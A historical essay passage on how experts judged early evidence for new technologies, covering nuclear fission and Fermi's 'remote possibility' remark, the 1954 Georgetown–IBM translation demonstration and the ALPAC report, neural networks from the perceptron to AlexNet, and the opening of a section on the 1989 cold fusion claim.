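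Meitner, whose family was Jewish, had escaped from Germany in July and was living in Sweden. Hahn wrote to her about the barium, and over Christmas she discussed it with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the electric charge of the protons counteracts it, almost completely in a nucleus as large as uranium's. A captured neutron could set the drop wobbling until it pinched in two. The halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts, which matched the energy available from the difference in mass. Because the whole nucleus changed shape, Gamow's barrier no longer ruled the process out.

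Back in Copenhagen, Frisch did the experiment that nobody had done properly in 1934. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) reported about 15 very large pulses a minute from a chamber lined with uranium. He saw none in several hours of checks with either the uranium or the neutron source removed. The number of pulses rose in proportion to the strength of the source, so they were not small pulses that happened to coincide. He submitted this paper and the one with Meitner on 16 January 1939, ten days after the barium result appeared in print.

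Niels Bohr, who had developed much of the theory that Meitner and Frisch used, accepted the explanation within minutes and took the news to America. Other laboratories detected the fragments within weeks, because the experiment needed only ordinary equipment and they now knew what to look for. Hahn and Strassmann were also unusually credible, since their result undermined several years of their own work.

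### Fermi's "remote possibility"

A chain reaction requires fission to release neutrons that split more nuclei, and in January 1939 nobody had yet measured whether a splitting nucleus releases any. Physicists had good reason to expect that it would, because heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the fragments would have neutrons to spare. Szilard saw this as soon as he heard about fission, and Fermi, who had just moved to New York, thought of it independently.

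Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such result from Germany, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Fermi. In Szilard's account, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

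Szilard told this story from memory some twenty years later. If it is accurate, Fermi was at worst moderately wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on such anecdotes, points out that one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so one case cannot show that he judged badly. The outcome does count slightly against him, because someone who had put the chance at 90% would have given it nine times as much probability, and because the argument from spare neutrons was already available.

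Fermi's wording was worse than his forecast. A reader of the essay objected that many people would take "remote possibility" to mean something like one chance in a thousand and act accordingly, and that a badly worded forecast can mislead as much as a wrong one. Fermi probably wasn't being discreet, because Szilard was the one asking for secrecy and Fermi preferred to publish. Szilard thought they both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The exchange is now often retold in debates about AI risk. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, is one example. People disagree about how much a few such remarks reveal about expert forecasts.

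Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Despite his doubts, Fermi borrowed the source and found them with a different experiment. A Paris group published the same finding first, on 18 March.

### From neutrons to a reactor

Physicists accepted fission quickly, but many misjudged how soon it would matter. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought that if anyone built a weapon, the next generation would do it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, records that even Szilard at first expected nuclear power to cost too much, though he did fear a bomb.

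The difficulty was getting k above 1 in ordinary uranium. Slow neutrons split only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of ordinary uranium, but fission produces fast neutrons. A reactor therefore needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi and Szilard first tried water and thought it would work, until a colleague, George Placzek, showed them that it absorbed too many neutrons. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite looked much better. From then on the physicists had a roadmap, and they could measure k and work to improve it.

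The American government moved more slowly. Fermi briefed the navy in March 1939, and nothing came of it. A letter from Albert Einstein, dated 2 August, reached President Roosevelt in October and led to a committee and $6,000 for research.

A bomb was a separate problem, because it needed a much faster reaction. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated how much pure uranium-235 it would take. Earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum put the minimum at about a pound. The true figure is in the tens of kilograms, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. The British government set up the MAUD committee to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. It was ready about a year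 and a half later than that.

The British work changed minds in America, where Fermi remained sceptical about a bomb. *Fermi and Szilard* dates the start of the joint project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant had alerted American colleagues to the memorandum.

On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had measured the neutrons as the team added layers and calculated in advance when the pile would sustain a reaction. The pile reached a neutron multiplication factor (k) of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt.

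## The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration of 1954

Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated machine translation in New York on 7 January 1954. The demonstration showed much less than most people thought at the time, whereas the Wrights' flights and the Rome uranium experiments had shown more. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701 computer. Within seconds, a printer produced each sentence in readable English.

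Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic, and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment more than theory. For the demonstration, his colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

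### How the system translated a sentence

Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences in advance and gave the computer only the vocabulary those sentences required. The dictionary had 250 entries, some whole words and others stems or endings. The historian John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, counts 61 sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is produced from coal".

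Each entry offered at most two English versions and had up to three code numbers. The first code determined which of six rules the program applied. The other two were signals for the rules attached to neighbouring entries. One rule swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". Two rules chose between the English versions by checking a code on the word before or after. Two more chose a version and also moved or omitted a word, and the last printed the first version.

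One of the reporters' favourite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, in Georgetown's own spelling of the Russian. The program processed it from left to right.

| Dictionary entry | English versions | What settled the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Only one version | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Next entry has code 222: take the second | angle |
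| -a | of / (nothing) | No code 23 just before: take the first and put it in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Only one version | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Code 25 on the ending of the next word: take the second | the relation |
| -yem | by / (nothing) | No code 23 just before | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of | No code 23 just before | of length |
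| dug- and -yi | arc; of | No code 23 just before | of arc |
| k | to / for | Next entry has code 221: take the first | to |
| radyius- and -u | radius; to / (nothing) | Code 23 on *k*: print nothing for the ending | radius |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The program used real grammar to choose between "coal" and "angle", because the two Russian words take different endings. Other choices worked only because Garvin knew which sentences were coming. "Relation" got its "the" from a code on the following word, while "magnitude", in the same position in its own phrase, got no article because its entry did not offer one. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and as "constitutes" after "law", because Garvin had given "Vladimir" and "law" different codes.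 The verb can also mean "is", so the program would have mistranslated a sentence saying that Vladimir was the director.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) points out that none of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. The demonstration was still genuine, because the program did run and, with a larger dictionary, could have translated more chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But Garvin had tailored the dictionary entries for the general sentences to this one occasion, and those sentences impressed reporters most.

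### "Five, perhaps three years"

The story made the front page of the New York Times, and many other newspapers relied on IBM's press release. *Electronic Translation* (1954), in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, followed the release closely and called the result "an unqualified success". It quoted Dostert, who called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation" and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in "important functional areas of several languages".

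Comparing the Georgetown demonstration to the Wrights' flight at Kitty Hawk was too generous. The Wrights had already solved control, the hardest part of flight, by the time they flew there, whereas the Georgetown system avoided the hardest part of translation, which is choosing the right meaning when the neighbouring words do not make it clear.

Some observers were more careful. A month after the demonstration, Neil Macdonald wrote in the magazine Computers and Automation that a vast amount of work remained. Other researchers were dismissive. They disliked hearing about research through newspapers, and they thought it wrong to show off such an incomplete system.

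### What would have tested the method

The demonstration was good evidence that a computer could look up words and follow rules for choosing and rearranging them, which no computer had done before. It gave almost no reason to expect that the same method could be extended to general translation. Garvin had fitted the dictionary to the sentences, so the output would have looked about as good whether or not the method could be extended.

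An earlier trial had the same weakness, because the linguists had also picked its sentences. They gave these Russian sentences and written instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials produced the right translations. This showed that the instructions required no judgement.

Unseen text would have been a much better test. A visitor who read Russian could have written new sentences from the list of 250 entries and exposed the system's limits in an afternoon. In 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed a later program that produced excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda. When people asked it to try other Russian text, the group refused, and Hutchins concludes that there had clearly been deception.

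The other useful test was how fast the number of rules grew with the vocabulary. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is about 17 times as many rules as in 1954 for 80 times the vocabulary. If the rules grew in proportion to the vocabulary, the system would need 480.

Even that understates the problem, because most of the work was in the codes, which had to give the right result for each combination of neighbours. 250 entries make 62,500 ordered pairs, and 20,000 make 400 million. Most of those pairs never occur, but any that do may need a new code, which can spoil a sentence that used to translate correctly.

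The team could have doubled the dictionary to 500 entries and counted the new rules, the altered codes and the old sentences that no longer translated correctly. This count would have given translation researchers a measure of progress, as k did for Fermi with his pile. A. F. R. Brown, who later worked on French at Georgetown, came close to doing this. He wrote procedures for one sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing and went on to the next. A method like this is scaling if the additions per sentence decline, and only accumulating special cases if they don't.

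### Funding and the first doubts

Georgetown received no official funding until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation awarded it a grant, apparently prompted by Soviet interest in the subject. The money actually came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's, and amounted to some $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. More than twenty researchers joined the project and gave the 1954 method its first serious examination. They wanted it to work, but after studying the coding for a few months they abandoned it.

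In 1951, MIT hired the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who became the first person appointed to study machine translation. By the end of the decade he thought the field's goal was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and the grammar of the sentence allows both meanings. Readers choose the second at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

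Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched much of the research, had suggested that a computer could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge of their own. When his colleagues asked why they could not give the machine that knowledge too, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know endless facts that they have never memorised. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences as people do.

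Bar-Hillel accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers. But as long as some occurred, a person would have to check the output, so he wanted the field to build systems that combined computers with human editors.

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the agencies paying for the research asked for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and the whole process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

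The committee also cited reading tests on Russian physics documents. People who read the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also little need to save on translators, since the US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

ALPAC's report printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from the 1954 experiment, and the 1954 sentences were far easier to read. A system based on Georgetown's later work had translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The report called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins criticises the committee for ignoring how artificial the 1954 demonstration was. That seems too harsh, since the report described those sentences as "simple, or selected, text"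 and added in a footnote that such results had no practical significance.

The ALPAC report backed long-term research on language and computers, though it is often remembered for ending American work on machine translation. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the research. Enthusiasm for machine translation had already faded. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's findings in Science, counted only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

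### Testing the first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel had also explained why capable researchers expected success so soon. They had quickly solved a large number of problems, but those were the easiest ones. For example, a Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four still has three possible translations, only 81 versions remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) and the job looks nearly finished. But those four words are the ones that nearby context could not settle. Bar-Hillel called this an instance of the "80% fallacy". The last 20% takes many times the effort spent on the first 80%, rather than the quarter that simple arithmetic suggests.

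In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the argument to all of artificial intelligence. He found the same pattern of quick success followed by unexpected difficulty in chess programs, problem solving and translation. He called translation the "most unequivocal failure", after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it. If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Nearly fifty years later Dreyfus was still making the point and credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first step fallacy". He argued that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, because an unnoticed obstacle may block the way.

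The Georgetown system's first step toward machine translation was to choose between two meanings of a word by checking a code on a nearby word. The remaining steps required knowledge of the world, which no number of extra codes would have supplied.

Exposing the fallacy removes a bad reason for optimism, but it gives no reason to think the goal is out of reach. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both made stronger claims than the fallacy supports. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen." Dreyfus held that progress in areas such as translation would have to wait for computers entirely different from digital ones. His own comparison, to climbing a tree to reach the moon, shows the gap in the argument, because the American moon programme was already well under way when he wrote, and it used rockets.

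Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, showed better judgment. He agreed with ALPAC that machine translation was useless at the time without human editing. But he told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible, and that "it is anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge.

### The route that worked

From about 1990, researchers at IBM and elsewhere replaced hand-written translation rules with programs that used large collections of human-translated sentences to estimate how likely each word or phrase was to correspond to another. A second set of estimates, made from text in the target language alone, favoured translations that read naturally. Bar-Hillel had seen little promise in statistical methods, and his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), included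 a critique of the "Overestimation of Statistics".

In the mid-2010s, neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, another 1950s demonstration, overtook the statistical systems. The large language models that followed easily handle Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but he did not foresee that a program could learn enough of it from text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for it.

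Translation systems now compete every year on new texts at WMT, the field's main conference, a kind of test the 1954 system never faced. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe entering all 23 translation directions using only general-purpose language models. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each text eight times, improving on the previous attempt each time, and then had Gemini compare the results in pairs to choose a winner. They also tried older automatic scoring programs on the previous year's translations into Chinese and Russian. Given eight translations of the same text, these programs picked the best one about as often as random guessing.

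The organisers have had to make the competition harder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". For the next round, WMT (2026) planned to test whether systems could keep to a glossary, translate the text inside a web page without breaking the page, and preserve the tone of informal writing such as "yuhuuuuuu". Languages with little written material still need special work. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), for example, describes a translation system for an Amazonian language and the collection of texts it is based on.

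## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet, 1958 to 2012

The neural networks that took over machine translation in the 2010s descend from the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory demonstrated to reporters in July 1958. A neural network consists of many simple units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Journalists expected far too much of the perceptron, but by 1970 most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) thought neural networks had almost no promise. Many specialists in computer vision still doubted them in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

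### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the unit fires, meaning that it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. After a correct answer nothing changes. If the unit fires when it should not, the learning rule subtracts 1 from the weight of every input that was on. If it fails to fire when it should, the rule adds 1 to each of those weights. (The full rule adjusts the threshold as well.)

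Suppose a unit has two light sensors and should fire only when both are on. Its threshold is fixed at 1.5. Rosenblatt started from random weights, as IISc's *The Perceptron* (2026) explains, and in this example they start at 2 and 0.

| Sensors on | Total | Does the unit fire? | Correct? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No | Yes | 2, 0 |
| Second | 0 | No | Yes | 2, 0 |
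| First | 2 | Yes | No | 1, 0 |
| Both | 1 | No | No | 2, 1 |
| Neither | 0 | No | Yes | 2, 1 |
| Second | 1 | No | Yes | 2, 1 |
| First | 2 | Yes | No | 1, 1 |
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1, 1 |

With weights of 1 and 1, the unit gets all four cases right, so the weights stop changing. Rosenblatt claimed that the rule finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections whenever such weights exist. According to the sociologist Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Marvin Minsky, who became Rosenblatt's chief critic, did not believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem.

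For some tasks no suitable weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, where the unit should fire when exactly one sensor is on. Call the threshold T and the weights w₁ and w₂:

- Neither sensor on: the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so T is at least 0.
- One sensor on: the unit must fire, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than T.
- Both sensors on: the unit must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ is at most T.

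But if each weight is greater than T, their sum is greater than 2T, which is at least T because T is not negative. The conditions contradict each other, so training cannot find weights that satisfy them all.

An extra unit between the sensors and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both sensors are on, and it feeds into the output unit with a weight of −2. If the sensors' own weights are 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, the total is 1 when one sensor is on and 0 when both are. Researchers call such in-between units hidden units. They were difficult to train because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and the examples give the right answer only for the output unit.

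### What reporters saw in July 1958

Rosenblatt had not yet built his machine, so he simulated it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. In a test on 100 squares, each at a random position on the left or right side of its field of view, the program identified the correct side 97 times. The Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project, announced its support at the same event.

The New York Times reported that the navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A second article, on 13 July, reported Rosenblatt's own forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He also said they needed only one more step, though a difficult one, to hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another.

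The demonstration was real, and because the squares appeared at random, nobody could have fitted the program to individual squares the way Garvin had fitted his dictionary to the Georgetown sentences. But telling left from right is easy for a single layer, which needs only positive weights for the sensors on one side and negative weights for those on the other. The perceptron treated two pictures as similar if they covered many of the same sensors. As Olazaran points out, it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared at random positions. Recognising a shape wherever it appears is a large part of seeing, and the demonstration did not test it. Treating speech translation as "one more step" from there was a clear case of the first-step fallacy.

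Rosenblatt (1962) criticized newspapers for behaving like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he had encouraged them in the summer of 1958, when he promised in his laboratory's magazine a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings" without human training or control (Rosenblatt, 1958). His technical work was more careful. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network, and he was especially pessimistic about separating a figure from its background.

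The finished machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors and filled a room. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes a film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher teaches a perceptron to tell men from women. The perceptron mistakes the Beatle George Harrison for a woman because of his hair, and the researcher presses a switch marked "wrong".

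### How a proof about one layer became a verdict on all of them

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and by the early 1960s their arguments at conferences drew spectators. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do.

The proofs went well beyond exclusive-or. In the Mark I, 512 units with fixed wiring sat between the sensors and the adjustable weights, and each could read up to 40 sensors. A unit that reads two sensors can detect whether exactly one is on, so Minsky and Papert asked how many sensors a unit would have to read as pictures got bigger. To judge whether the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one unit has to read the entire picture. To judge whether a figure is all in one piece, some units have to read more points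 as the picture grows, many hundreds for a picture of 100 by 100. The perceptron was attractive because it combined many small local observations, but it could not do either task that way, though an ordinary computer program could do both easily.

All this applied to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to deeper networks] is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many people nonetheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

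Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and his history shows that the field was in trouble well before the book came out. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer, and noted that nobody had a general way to train the layers in between. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University looked for one. They "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", Widrow recalled, and around 1965 they turned to applying their single-layer learning rule to antennas and telephone lines, where it worked very well. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's students and switched to symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols.

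By 1969, David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, was one of the few people with a reason to point out what the proofs left open. In a 1970 review he complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. He also noted that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human vision need not do so either. This was a fair reply about parity, but it was less useful to anyone who wanted a working machine, and Block had no training method to offer.

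Competition for funding intensified the dispute. Papert later acknowledged that part of the motive for the book was that funds and energy were being "dissipated" on misleading attempts to apply networks. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency, another part of the Defense Department, could spend millions and backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt never got the money for the large machine he wanted, and he lost more support when Congress limited military research to work of direct military use. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his forty-third birthday.

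Olazaran argues that the mathematics did not compel the field to abandon networks, and that the rejection was a social outcome made possible by the success of symbolic AI and its funding. He is right about the gap between what Minsky and Papert proved and what people concluded. But his own interviews suggest that technical failure mattered more than he allows. Three capable groups that wanted deeper networks to work had spent years failing to train them. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had used the book as proof that networks were "universally bad". Minsky seemed less troubled in 1981, when he told an interviewer that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons.

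### Back-propagation and its first uses

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the missing training method widely known. Others had found it earlier, including Paul Werbos, who described it in a 1974 doctoral thesis that few people noticed. The method, back-propagation, replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight makes a tiny change in the output. The program measures the error at the output, then works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule to find how the error depends on each weight. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the program lowers that weight slightly. It can therefore correct the weights of hidden units without being given target outputs for those units.

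The first demonstrations were small. One network learned 100 facts about the relationships in two family trees and then correctly supplied the four it had not seen. This showed that hidden units could learn useful patterns by themselves. But a programmer who knew what "uncle" means could have written a short program that got all 104 right. Even Dean Pomerleau, who worked on networks at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that his colleagues often kept to "toy problems".

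Pomerleau's network, ALVINN, steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a coarse camera picture and readings from a laser range finder, and each of its 45 steering outputs stood for a different turn, from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau (1989) reported in *ALVINN* that after training on 1,200 simulated road scenes, the network drove 400 metres along a path through woods at half a metre per second. The university's conventional system, for which programmers had worked out how to find the road, drove the same course at one metre per second, but on a faster computer. That system had taken many months to develop, while training ALVINN took half an hour once Pomerleau had his road simulator.

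A later version learned by watching a person drive for about five minutes. Because a careful driver never shows a network how to recover from a mistake, the program shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed, and calculated the correct steering for each. Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this version reached 20 miles per hour, which was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other system had driven it. After learning on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, however, it swerved from side to side when it drove back with the ditch on the left. It had learned to steer by the ditch because the road was hard to make out.

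The strongest competition was in Germany. Dickmanns (2002) describes how his group used control engineering, with programs that tracked the road and the vehicle's motion from frame to frame. In 1987 the group's van, VaMoRs, drove more than 20 kilometres of empty Autobahn at up to 96 km/h, according to Dyna Vision, a website about the work. That was three times the best speed ALVINN reached three years later. Someone choosing a method for self-driving cars in 1990 had good reason to prefer the German one, even though a clear motorway is easier to drive than a dirt track and ALVINN adapted to new roads far more quickly.

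Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained networks to read handwritten postcodes. These were convolutional networks, and the later ones are known as LeNet. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. A network that has learned a stroke in one corner can therefore recognise it in another, which solves much of the problem that Rosenblatt's machine could not solve. In 1989 the group trained a network on 7,291 digits from envelopes, and it misread 5% of 2,007 new ones. By 1998 a larger network, trained on 60,000 digits, misread 0.8% of a standard test set, and banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques.

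LeNet's error rate of 0.8% was excellent, but the best competing method, the support vector machine, matched it on the same digits. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. It had a cleaner mathematical theory than a neural network and needed less tuning. LeNet was good evidence that networks could read digits, but it gave little reason to think they would beat other methods at harder tasks.

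### Why the doubts lasted

Networks with many layers should have been the most powerful, but they were the hardest to train. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, concede that back-propagation fell short of its advocates' very high expectations in the 1980s. Many researchers concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. In hindsight, such networks needed far more labelled examples and far more computing power. Most collections of labelled images held tens of thousands, and a network with millions of weights can memorise that many without learning anything that applies to new ones.

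Some vision researchers also objected to neural networks on principle. Around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues because, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues, a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that designing one required a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky's team won the argument, so it is hardly a neutral source. The objection is reasonable for someone who wants to understand vision, but it has no bearing on whether a network can recognise what is in an image.

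### AlexNet and the hidden answers

ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs from the web, removed the shortage of data. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which entrants received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and then labelled a separate set. A program could name five categories for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

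Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, which were developed for video games but are also good at doing many simple calculations at once. The team used a simpler unit that made training several times faster, and they shifted and mirrored the pictures to create more training examples, much as Pomerleau had done.

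AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, nearly eleven percentage points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 16.4%, the team's score without extra training pictures.) On a test set this large, chance would shift a score by only about a tenth of a point. The 2010 winner's error rate was 28.2%, so the runner-up's was about two points lower after two more years of work on hand-designed methods.

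The design of the contest made the result hard to dismiss. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers published the answers to the 2010 test but kept the later ones hidden, to discourage entrants from tuning their programs to the test. Entrants uploaded their labels and the organisers marked them. Every entrant had to label unseen pictures, whereas Lukjanow's group could refuse to translate unseen Russian in 1961. The comparison with other methods was also unusually fair. Inventors who test their own system against a rival's may not try very hard to get the best out of the rival's, but here the people who believed in each method had entered it themselves and wanted to win.

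Sceptics could also check AlexNet's result themselves, because the team released its training code and any university department could afford the hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues suggested how to improve on the result. They found that removing any of the convolutional layers made the network worse, and they expected better results simply from faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

Other groups took up the method at once. By 2014 the two best entries were deep neural networks, with error rates of 6.7% and 7.3%. In 2015 the winner reached 3.57%, below the error rate of about 5% for a trained person. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit the 2012 result with the "rapid adoption" of deep learning in computer vision. They were the approach's best-known advocates, but the list of winners supports their account.

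### Was the field wrong to doubt?

In 1970 researchers were right to doubt single-layer perceptrons and to doubt that anyone would soon train deeper ones. No one had yet demonstrated a trained deep network. Their mistake was to treat Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks as proven. That mistake probably delayed back-propagation, since Werbos found the method within a few years while hardly anyone was looking. A few grants of the size Rosenblatt used to get would have been sensible. The mistake is much less likely to have delayed anything like AlexNet. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the circuits for large networks would have been unaffordable for decades, and a rough calculation supports this. AlexNet's two graphics cards could perform at most about three trillion operations a second, while the fastest computer of 1970 could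 perform about 36 million. At that rate, AlexNet's week of training would have taken more than a thousand years.

By 1990 ALVINN could drive and LeCun's network could read postcodes, so anyone who still called neural networks useless was ignoring good evidence. It was still reasonable to doubt that they would come to dominate computer vision, because other methods drove faster and nobody had the data or the computers to find out whether much larger networks would do much better. The enthusiasts were eventually proved right, but those who expected neural networks to dominate the field in the 1990s were about twenty years too early.

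The doubters of 2010 have the weakest case. ImageNet and suitable graphics cards already existed. That year a group in Switzerland used a graphics card to train a large network that misread only 0.35% of the standard handwritten digits, less than half the error rate of the best methods of 1998. Digits are not photographs, and after two decades of disappointment it was fair to think that a network would probably lose the ImageNet contest, but not to assume, as Krizhevsky and colleagues say most vision researchers did, that learning from labelled examples alone would never work on natural images. Testing that assumption took skill and months of programming, but the hardware cost only about as much as a good laptop. Even someone who gave the network a one in ten chance should have wanted to see the result.

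## Cold fusion, 1989

Nuclear fusion joins two light nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. In the sun, temperatures of millions of degrees drive nuclei together hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, told a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had produced fusion in a small glass cell at room temperature. Many laboratories already had what they needed to test the claim, unlike the early doubters of neural networks. By the summer most scientists had correctly rejected it.

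### The cell and the heat

The cell held a palladium rod, surrounded by a coil of platinum wire, in heavy water. The hydrogen in heavy water is deuterium, which has a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. An electric current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, much of which soaked into the palladium.

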